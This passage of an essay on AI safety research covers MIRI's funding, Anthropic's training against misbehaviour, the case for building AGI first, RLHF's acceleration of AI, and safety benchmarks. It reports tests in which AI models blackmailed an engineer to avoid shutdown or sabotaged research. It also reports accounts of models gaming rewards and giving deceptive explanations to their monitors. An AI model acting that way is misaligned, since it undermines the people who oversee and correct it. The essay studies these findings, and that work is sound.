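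The reviewers mostly thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, impressed its outside reviewer. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, and ten years later every leading system is built with deep learning.

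Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers.

Several facts weaken this verdict. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. The sample favoured newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most favourable. Open Philanthropy and its advisers also believed that safety research works best when it stays close to the most advanced machine learning, which put a theoretical programme at a disadvantage. Still, the forecast about deep learning has held up well, and it did not depend on the quality of MIRI's mathematics.

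Much of the case for funding MIRI at all rested on its work outside technical research. It had been among the first to describe in detail the problem of giving an AI the right values, and it had inspired or helped other researchers whose work Open Philanthropy thought useful. But Open Philanthropy believed that the way MIRI communicated had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. If so, a safety organisation can reduce the influence of other people's safety research as well as its own.

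In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the sum it had turned down. The main reason was a single review, in which a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation was very positive about "logical induction", the result that had been confidential the year before. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's work. It had also made several other grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. Although its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical, it was paying for a nontrivial chance that the research would be extremely valuable, partly because nobody else was doing anything like it. That was a reasonable bet, but an admiring review of a piece of mathematics is little evidence that anyone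 building AI will use it.

### What safety research does to current models

The clearest examples of safety research changing a leading model now come from the companies that train the models. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models from across the industry faced invented dilemmas and sometimes behaved very badly, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what the company did about this in Claude, its own family of models. Olah, who had judged MIRI's papers ten years earlier, is a co-author.

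They traced the problem mainly to a gap in training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests gave the model tools and let it act. They think the model, trained on a good deal of science fiction, treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

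They then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI giving good ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
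| More examples of that kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone had surprisingly little effect, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped far more. The advice examples were by far the most efficient, although they show a human facing the dilemma and the AI only talking about it. Their quality mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's account of the values and character it wants Claude to have. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate was 19%.

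The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, while training on examples that resembled the test mostly improved scores on that test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such examples, and the model then almost never blackmailed anyone. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, in situations unlike those in its training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

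Training on both documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also improved behaviour in new situations. It cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used the successful methods to train every model it has released since Opus 4.5.

Safety research influences these models, but its reach is limited. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They cannot rule out that Claude would do serious harm in situations they did not test, and they describe the alignment of superintelligent models as an unsolved problem. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey set out the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. Lindsey wrote that alignment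 training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Lindsey's statement is compatible with the results from May, in which some training carried over and some did not. But Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why their best methods work, so they have little basis for predicting whether the same methods will work on a much more capable model. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic's staff, takes most current language models to be pretty well aligned, and its title refers to the problem of aligning future models. *Alignment is not solved* is more hopeful. It argues that if humans could work out how to align a superintelligence, an automated researcher of human ability could too, and that Claude is getting close to being one. Such a researcher would help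 a great deal if people could trust its results, but they would need some success in alignment before they could trust them.

These methods have spread through Anthropic's models partly because they reduce performance so little. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude searched for ways to correct bad behaviour in other models, and the company excluded any method that hurt a model's general abilities, so the remaining methods sacrifice almost no performance by design. Karnofsky's argument from 2012 does not apply to such a method, because even a reckless developer could use it without falling behind. But researchers who look only for methods that preserve performance may miss the ones that a more dangerous system will need. The safety research that now has this influence is experimental work by people with access to the models, which is very different from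 a theory that an outside institute completes in advance.

### The objection to building first

The other option is to build the machine yourself, which an early critic of the institute's plan opposed. Suppose *N* projects around the world are trying to build AGI, and any of them might come close enough to succeeding to cause a catastrophe. If the institute starts another, there are *N* + 1 dangerous projects, however good its intentions. It would also be trying to make its AI general, independent of humans and able to improve itself without limit, which were the features it considered most dangerous. The critic preferred limited tools that would make the existing projects less likely to go wrong.

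A defender replied that the institute would add less to the danger as *N* grew, because it would be one project among many. Its contribution to safety would stay the same or grow, since its work might help whichever project won.

Suppose, for illustration, that each existing project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, and that a careful newcomer has a 5% chance. With one existing project, the newcomer raises the total risk from 10% to 14.5%. With five, it raises the total from 41.0% to 43.9%. The increase is smaller when there are more projects, as the defender claims, but the risk still rises. The newcomer can offset this increase only by making the other projects safer. If there is one other project, the newcomer must reduce that project's risk from 10% to about 5.3%. If there are five, it must reduce each one's risk to about 9.1%.

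The result changes if the first system finished prevents all the others, so that only its risk matters. If all six projects are equally likely to finish first, the average risk is 9.2%, less than the 10% without the newcomer, because the careful project sometimes finishes first instead of a careless one. The institute, which expected a fast intelligence explosion, pictured the future this way. In that case, building first can work even if nobody else adopts the theory. If several companies build comparable systems within weeks of one another, it is better to model the risks as independent.

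Another defender started from Yudkowsky's view that an AGI built without a theory of Friendliness would almost certainly be fatal. If so, the risk of not trying is roughly the chance that somebody else builds an AGI, and a Friendly project makes things worse only if its own chance of failing is higher. If the failure rate is above 90%, as Karnofsky estimated, trying makes sense only for someone more than 90% sure that somebody else will build an AGI. This defence, too, assumes that a successful project would remove the risk from all other AGI projects.

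None of these calculations accounts for the possibility that a newcomer makes everyone develop AI faster. That was a small worry with a charity of the institute's size, but it is a serious one with Anthropic.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic has said that it stays at the frontier of AI development because "you can't do safety from second place". Karnofsky made the case at greater length in an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2025, after he had joined the company. He pointed out that he was not neutral, since he is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder. The marriage gave him a large financial stake in the company's success.

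Karnofsky described three ways a company with some of the most powerful or popular models can reduce risk. It can find safety measures that are cheap enough for a competitive business, which puts pressure on other companies to use them too. It can show that a reputation for responsibility helps with things like recruiting, so that rivals try to match it. And it can publicly report how its models behave in tests and in use, which helps whatever its competitors do.

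The first of these is Christiano's second approach, lowering the tax. Karnofsky thought that a company that acts wisely could gain a lot of safety for a very small tax. He had seen something similar work at Open Philanthropy, which funded campaigns to get companies to sell only eggs from cage-free hens. Companies often agreed quickly, because the change was cheap and a few protesters brought bad publicity. A law would have done more but was much harder to win. He accepted that this method improves a situation without making it good, and he saw no way to make the risk from AI low without government policy. He did not expect every company to adopt the measures. Historically, he said, the good side usually wins if it has 90% of the resources, and the AIs of several responsible companies might detect and counter a rogue one.

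In 2012 he relied on the fact that a reckless developer would not devote resources to safety. By 2025 he proposed addressing this by making safety require almost no extra resources.

Wiblin put to Karnofsky the common complaint that Anthropic makes a race worse. On this view, every company would rather go slowly but speeds up for fear of the others, so anyone who joins in is part of the problem. Karnofsky thought this was wrong about AI, because too many of the companies do not want to slow down and do not believe in the risks. He expected Anthropic's rivals to be delighted if it stopped. He also thought that if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because other people would supply the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slower pace, but he thought the overall effect would be bad.

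He had been more hesitant before he joined. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he listed a successful and careful AI company as one of four parts of a plan for advanced AI. He thought it could pay for safety research, influence regulation and, if it had the most powerful systems first, use them to make later ones safe instead of rushing ahead. But he also said such a company could do a lot of harm, by taking the place of someone who would have used the same money and expertise better, or by leaving everyone with less time to work out what was going on. He did not want anyone to think he was recommending that people start AI companies.

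His 2025 argument has a weak point. He expects other companies to copy safety measures that Anthropic shows are cheap, yet he expects them to barely respond to its competition. If rivals watch Anthropic closely enough to copy its precautions, they presumably also notice when it releases a better model. He may be right that they would race only "slightly" slower without Anthropic, but that is his guess about what other people would do, and he gave no estimate of how much slower.

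### Carlsmith's doubts

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts much of this case but is far gloomier about it. He had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy since 2019, and moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help write Claude's constitution. His essay is unusually frank about his new employer.

He thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part in it. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he knows of is either to get lucky or to have weaker AIs solve the problem quickly, under intense commercial and political pressure. He believes a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow Anthropic or any of its competitors to build superintelligence with current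 knowledge.

Even so, he thinks Anthropic is good for the world in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. A leading company can do useful things that others cannot, such as studying frightening behaviour in the most advanced models and publishing the results, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but concedes that this comparison may mislead, because it also depends on what else Anthropic's staff would be doing. He is also wary of any story in which the company does good at a crippling cost to its business. He can imagine a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

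Carlsmith also considers whether Anthropic broke its word. Some early investors had the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. He thinks a broken promise would count against the company, but he also notes that it took costly steps to hold back in its early years, which suggests to him that its reluctance was real and later gave way. Either way, anyone who relied on that reluctance would have been wrong about what the company would do.

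Some readers were not persuaded. One wrote that the essay read like a full justification for not taking the job, and that Carlsmith had overlooked the obvious alternative of working for an international treaty that would restrain every company. Another, replying to the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, asked why he was comfortable taking shares in the company. The reader argued that someone who may have to judge whether further training is safe should not stand to lose a lot of money by saying it isn't. Carlsmith had written that he meant to stay financially comfortable even if the shares lost value, but he accepted that some risk of distorted incentives would remain.

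### The critics in 2026

By late 2026 critics had a longer list of complaints. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces one by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. It includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Calvin also objected to a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

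The complaint most relevant to building first is about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company means to take as its models become more dangerous. Calvin wrote that the third version dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance that the risk was under control. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". It lists what Anthropic will do by itself and, separately, what it would like every company to be required to do. Mowshowitz objected that if safety requires the second list, doing less cannot keep people safe.

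Amodei answered Calvin with his own list: Anthropic had supported a California safety law and export controls, aggressively filtered out biological information, delayed a model called Mythos, and refused to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that these actions had hurt the company considerably, though he thought other legitimate considerations had forced the decision in several cases. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he judges that Anthropic cares more about safety than OpenAI does, but that many of its staff expect to muddle through by being better at running things. He thinks its approach is good if the problem is difficult but solvable with its methods, and that otherwise the outlook is grim for everyone.

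Both lists can be accurate. Anthropic has made real sacrifices for safety, and it has also withdrawn the promise that mattered most to people who supported it as a careful builder. The value of having such a company at the front depends on what it will do when caution means giving up a lot. Since Anthropic withdrew the promise, outsiders have had to rely more on its judgement.

### A narrow lead

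Anthropic has at least reached the front of the field. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, had set a record score of 174 on the index. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2.

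Karnofsky once doubted that a company could keep up with the leaders while giving priority to safety. Anthropic has kept up, but that doesn't settle whether it has given priority to safety. A lead of about a week gives a company very little time for precautions before a rival passes it, and is nothing like the decisive lead that the institute had in mind when it planned to build first. With two companies this close, the critic's *N* + 1 independent dangers describe the situation better than a race that only one system wins, so Anthropic's effect on the total risk depends heavily on what it does for its rivals' safety.

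The second half of the doubt is harder to settle. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were alarmed by their own companies' unreleased models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises their two main worries. One is that reinforcement learning can teach an advanced model to game its rewards and get around its guardrails. The other is that models increasingly hide their reasoning, and that the most advanced ones have given deceptive explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

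The sources are anonymous and the other newspapers were repeating Axios, so these reports amount to one piece of evidence. It still counts against the plan of building first, which assumes that a careful company's most powerful system will be much safer than a careless one's. People at the careful company have the same fears about their models as people at its main rival. One researcher quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* expected that models smarter than their makers would be able to trick them. Keeping such a model inside the company does not solve this, as Anthropic's own spokesperson told Axios, and the first system powerful enough to decide humanity's future might be one the public has never used.

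The same reports contain some evidence in Anthropic's favour. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security. The spokesperson also said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

Those costs are now larger and fall on more people. When Carlsmith's essay came out, one reader asked whether investors would replace Amodei if he gave up the race. Another replied that, as far as they knew, a trust set up to protect the company's mission controlled three of the five board seats in November 2024, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. In premarket trading on the morning the Axios report appeared, the shares fell below their original sale price for the first time.

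## How safety work speeds up AI

A capabilities externality is an unintended gain in AI capabilities from safety research. For example, a safety team may only want to stop a model from inventing facts, but a model that invents fewer facts is also a better product, and revenue from it helps pay for a more powerful model.

How much such a gain matters depends on replaceability, meaning how soon others would have done the same work anyway. Suppose a safety team publishes a method that makes AI progress 5% faster, and somebody else would have found it 24 months later. In those 24 months the field makes as much progress as it would otherwise have made in 25.2, so AGI arrives about five weeks sooner. If somebody else would have found the method after two months, AGI arrives three days sooner. AGI arrives sooner by roughly the speed-up multiplied by the time until others would have found the method.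 Most arguments about whether safety research has hastened AI are about one of those two numbers.

### Training on human preferences

The most debated example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, for the sake of alignment. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to train it to do what humans, perhaps helped by AI assistants, rate highly. He considered testing the idea with a program in place of the human judges, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use people from the start. The first experiments trained AIs to control simulated robots and play Atari games. The team then moved on to language models, and some of its members began turning the method into something OpenAI could sell.

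A language model starts out by learning to predict the next piece of text on web pages. If a user asks it a question, it may reply with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they turned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, into a model that tries to answer. They hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

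1. The contractors wrote good answers to a range of requests, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 requests.
2. The model wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings.
3. The first model answered about 31,000 further requests. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

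The reward model gives each answer a number *r*. Its training fits those numbers so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Two answers with the same score each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while an answer two points ahead has an 88% chance. The third step trains the model to maximise *r* minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced in the first step. Without the penalty, it might produce strange answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. The method saves human labour because people find it easier to rank answers than to write them, and because the reward model can keep scoring answers after the contractors have finished ranking.

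The result was called InstructGPT. Contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the full-sized model the same way, contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and about 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given examples of good answers.

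Some of the improvements were in safety. On a test of common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. When the answer was supposed to come only from a text the user had supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but it was not significantly less biased. It also got worse at some standard tests of reading and translation, which Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They reversed most of this decline by mixing in some of the original kind of training.

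The small model was better than the large one at giving people what they had asked for, though it did not know more. On that measure, the training helped more than making the model a hundred times larger. This is a very large capabilities externality if usefulness counts as a capability, but a much smaller one if only underlying knowledge and reasoning count. Customers pay for usefulness, and on 27 January 2022 OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that the InstructGPT models were now the default on its commercial service, crediting techniques developed through its alignment research. Safety research therefore clearly improved a commercial product.

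### ChatGPT and the $10 billion

At the end of November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free and easy-to-use chatbot trained with RLHF. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Critics within the safety community blamed RLHF for the excitement over ChatGPT. Christiano defended his work on RLHF in an essay in early 2023. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) quotes parts of that essay and responds to them.

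Christiano argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems. RLHF would matter more later, he argued, but by then companies would have strong reasons to develop it themselves. He expected safety researchers to contribute little to total progress in capabilities, because they were a small fraction of the field and were not trying to speed it up. He also thought it unwise to delay AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want, and compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that painful taxes would turn the public against taxation.

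His positive case was that researchers could hardly work on the harder problems of alignment until somebody had put a basic solution into practice and seen how it failed. Several more ambitious proposals, such as having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same techniques.

One commenter was baffled that Christiano called RLHF commercially unimportant just after ChatGPT's success, since the commenter thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The commenter said ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, which might be equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed at least half of that to RLHF. The commenter added that some safety researchers had earlier assured people RLHF would not have such an effect, reasoning that companies would already be working on it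 if it were commercially valuable.

Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3. OpenAI had recently released two models that allowed a rough comparison, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with full RLHF. He thought the second was only modestly better. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was built for conversation, anyone could try it, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought the public would have noticed soon anyway, perhaps with GPT-4.

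Within weeks the two sides were also arguing over Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft put into its Bing search engine and that became notorious for its hostility to users. An outside commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF and argued that, if so, it showed that RLHF could make the difference between a product a company can sell and one it can't. Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not.

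Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because the two OpenAI models may have differed in other ways and outsiders could only guess how Sydney was trained. I put more weight on the commenter's point about robustness than on the average quality of answers, because a large company's willingness to release a chatbot depends on how badly the chatbot can behave. But even if someone showed convincingly that ChatGPT needed RLHF, we still wouldn't know how soon another company would have produced the same thing.

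### Would others have done it?

The commenter pointed out that between the releases of GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022, the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to set up its own system for RLHF was Anthropic, whose founders had come from OpenAI. Christiano answered that John Schulman, who led the team behind ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. The commenter was not persuaded, because Schulman was also partly motivated by safety. If other safety researchers would have done the same work, that does little to clear the safety community as a whole of responsibility.

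Another participant argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers who did it achieved nothing, and if others would not have, they accelerated AI. Christiano replied that most science has its effect by getting something done sooner and in a different way. He is right that an early start can have value even when somebody else would eventually have done the work. But the harm also depends on how early the work was done. A safety researcher cannot claim credit for bringing the benefits forward by five years and then say that the work accelerated AI by only a few months, unless the commercial uses came much later than the scientific ones. Christiano believed this was true of RLHF, because his team was working on it before it had much commercial importance and companies would have taken it up once it did.

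Conjecture, a company working on alignment, disputed that companies could be relied on to find such methods promptly, because few researchers worked at the frontier of machine learning and they had not been under much market pressure before ChatGPT. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small group of enthusiasts of the text adventure game AI Dungeon knew about this a few years before it became widely known. AI companies then began training their models to reason this way, and the models improved significantly. This is decent evidence that an obvious and valuable method can go unused for years.

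Conjecture also argued that small early gains have large later effects because AI progress is exponential. This is only partly right. Suppose capabilities, on some scale, double every year, and a new method raises them by 10% once. The gap between capabilities with and without the method keeps growing, but the method brings each later level forward by only about seven weeks, whether that level is two years away or twenty. To bring AGI forward by a growing margin, a method has to raise the rate of progress, for example by attracting more investors and researchers. ChatGPT plausibly did this, but InstructGPT on its own probably did not.

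Its other, stronger argument is that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher dismisses their own as negligible. A hundred researchers who each bring AGI forward by three days together bring it forward by ten months. Conjecture wanted anyone who advances capabilities for the sake of alignment to have an overwhelmingly convincing case, since people already stand to gain money and prestige from believing such arguments, and one group can go ahead without anyone else's agreement. The benefits of safety research also add up across researchers, so the argument doesn't show that the total effect is bad, only that each researcher needs to weigh a small harm against what may be an equally small benefit.

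### The estimates

Christiano and the commenter eventually expressed their disagreement in weeks. The commenter was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of AI investment in 2023, including spending inside companies like Google. Christiano accepted that, under this broad definition, ChatGPT had added $10 billion, or 2% to 5%. He translated this into one or two weeks of acceleration, or less than a week if the extra money came in only one year. The commenter thought the extra money would speed up AGI three to five times as much as ordinary AI spending, because more of it would go to companies trying to build AGI directly. The commenter also gave some probability to ChatGPT having made the race much worse.

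| What brought AGI forward | Whose guess | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| An extra 2–5% of AI investment | Christiano | One to two weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT as a whole | Christiano | One to four weeks |
| ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition | The commenter | Eight to sixteen weeks |

The highest figure is a little under four months. The commenter credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so RLHF would account for at least one to two months of it. Christiano's figures for his own work imply that he accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years. He guessed that this put him among the hundred people who had accelerated it most, but not the top ten.

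These are guesses from a comment thread, and Christiano was judging his own work. But two people who disagreed strongly about RLHF gave estimates within about a factor of ten of each other, and neither thought it had brought AGI forward by years. Whether losing a few weeks or months is serious depends on what safety researchers would have done with that time.

Christiano also conceded that the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they had helped to train large language models at all. He considered RLHF a smaller matter. This concession has received less attention than the figures.

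### Looking inside models

Interpretability researchers try to find out which parts of a neural network do what, for instance to tell whether a model is deceiving its users. Knowing how a machine works usually helps people build a better one, and some alignment researchers have worried about this for years. There are surprisingly few clear public cases of interpretability research speeding up AI.

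The best-known example began at Anthropic. In 2022 its researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. They thought these parts explained much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Later that year a team centred at Stanford was trying to replace attention, the computation-heavy mechanism by which most language models relate each word to the others. The team built a small test of what induction heads do and found that existing alternatives to attention did badly on it. It then designed a new component, called H3, to do well on the test. H3 came close to attention at predicting ordinary text, and a hybrid that kept two layers of attention did slightly better than a model that used attention throughout.

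Interpretability research at Anthropic, a safety company, helped a Stanford team develop H3, a better design for language models. The research probably sped up AI only slightly, because H3 did not replace attention in the leading models and the team also used tests unrelated to Anthropic's discovery.

Studying the inside of one model can help to improve the next, as happened with a major company's product in 2025, though that work did not start with safety research and it would be wrong to attribute the improvement to the safety community. Researchers who wanted long conversations to take less computation had noticed that models often direct much of their attention to the first word of a text, apparently because the attention has to go somewhere. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it gave each unit of attention a learned way to attend to nothing.

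The effect of interpretability research inside AI companies is harder to know, because an interpretability team can explain a fault in a model to the people training it without publishing anything. The claim that interpretability has sped up AI a great deal is therefore mostly an inference from how useful such knowledge ought to be. Nobody in the RLHF debate tried to estimate the speed-up in weeks.

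### What safety benchmarks measure

Researchers often measure progress in safety with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. If a benchmark mostly measures general ability, a company can improve its safety score simply by training a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated how common such benchmarks were. The title is the paper's term for presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

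The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of capability, such as mathematics and common sense. They put the tests on the same scale and found the single direction along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation among them. A model's position along this direction was its capabilities score. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings, from −100% for exactly reversed orders to 100% for identical ones. Two capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so a safety benchmark that correlated about as strongly with the capabilities score was hard to distinguish from another capability test.

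| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| TAP | Resisting attempts to talk the model past its safeguards | −42.8% |
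| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. These included TruthfulQA, the misconceptions test on which InstructGPT had done well, and MT-Bench, which measures much the same thing that RLHF trains for. More capable models did worse on several others, because they flattered users more and contained more information that would help someone make a weapon. Ren and colleagues concluded that intuition is a poor guide to whether a benchmark measures something separate from capability, and that anyone introducing a new benchmark should report its correlation with capability.

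Their results are now two years old, and later studies complicate them. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. Its official score had a correlation of 0.76 with a widely used test of general knowledge. The ability to recognise harmless behaviour as harmless, measured from the same answers, had a correlation of only 0.16 with that test, down from 0.85 when nine models had been tested. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and a test of willingness to carry out harmful tasks also disappeared when the number of models rose from 7 to 18.

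A program that always answers "unsafe" gets an official R-Judge score of 0.69, which beats five of the 21 real models. So a high safety score may reflect neither capability nor safety. Wang and colleagues also found that models with more general knowledge did better at ordinary tasks but were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios.

Other recent findings are mixed on whether more capable models are safer. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long computer-use tasks and found that models that followed instructions better were generally safer, though still not reliably safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and reports early signs from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Some of the disagreement is about what safety means. *How Should AI Safety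 Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) uses these correlations to measure capabilities externalities in its proposal for a fund that would pay for alignment research. It calls interpretability "dual", meaning that the work serves both alignment and capabilities, and it rates each project by its correlation with Ren and colleagues' capabilities score. A project at zero would be purely safety work. The fund would refuse any project above a threshold set below the point where the contribution to capabilities outweighs the gain in safety.

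I think this infers too much from the correlation. More capable models tend to score higher on a benchmark, but that doesn't show that working on the benchmark makes models more capable. A researcher might make one model more truthful without improving anything else about it. A low correlation doesn't make research harmless, either. Resistance to attacks was negatively related to capability in 2024, yet a company can sell a model much more widely if users can't get it to write malware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues more generally that alignment difficulties may hold back capabilities, because developers cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems, whether for customers or for automated research. If that is right, almost any alignment method that works will speed something up, including methods unrelated to a capability benchmark.

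### Safety research that uses up computing power

Safety research can also slow AI progress, because safety experiments at an AI company run on the same chips that train and test its next model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. If the 5% would otherwise have gone to capability research, that research has about 9% less computing power, and the frontier moves more slowly. If the 5% would otherwise have gone to serving customers, capability research loses nothing directly.

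Anthropic has said that it divides a single pool of computing power among research, model development, customers and internal use, and that demand usually exceeds supply. Safety research there therefore competes with capabilities work for it. But this slows the company down only if the safety research doesn't earn enough to buy more chips. A project like InstructGPT probably earned back the cost of its computing power many times over, whereas a study of how a model might deceive its overseers may never recover its cost.

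### Warnings that attracted builders

In February 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. The newsletter Smoking Robot interpreted the remark as a retort, since Yudkowsky had recently been blaming people like Altman for humanity's coming end. Yudkowsky had written two months earlier that, as far as he could remember, the two had never met, so any influence he had on Altman came through his writing and the people it reached.

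Altman had a reason to tease him and was not present when DeepMind was founded, but the outline of what Altman said about the company is well supported. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's three founders, both spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010, the year they started the company. Hassabis has said that they wanted to meet Thiel, who was then funding the Singularity Institute, and that they got their chance through the Summit. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor, and Tallinn also invested. Google bought the company in 2014.

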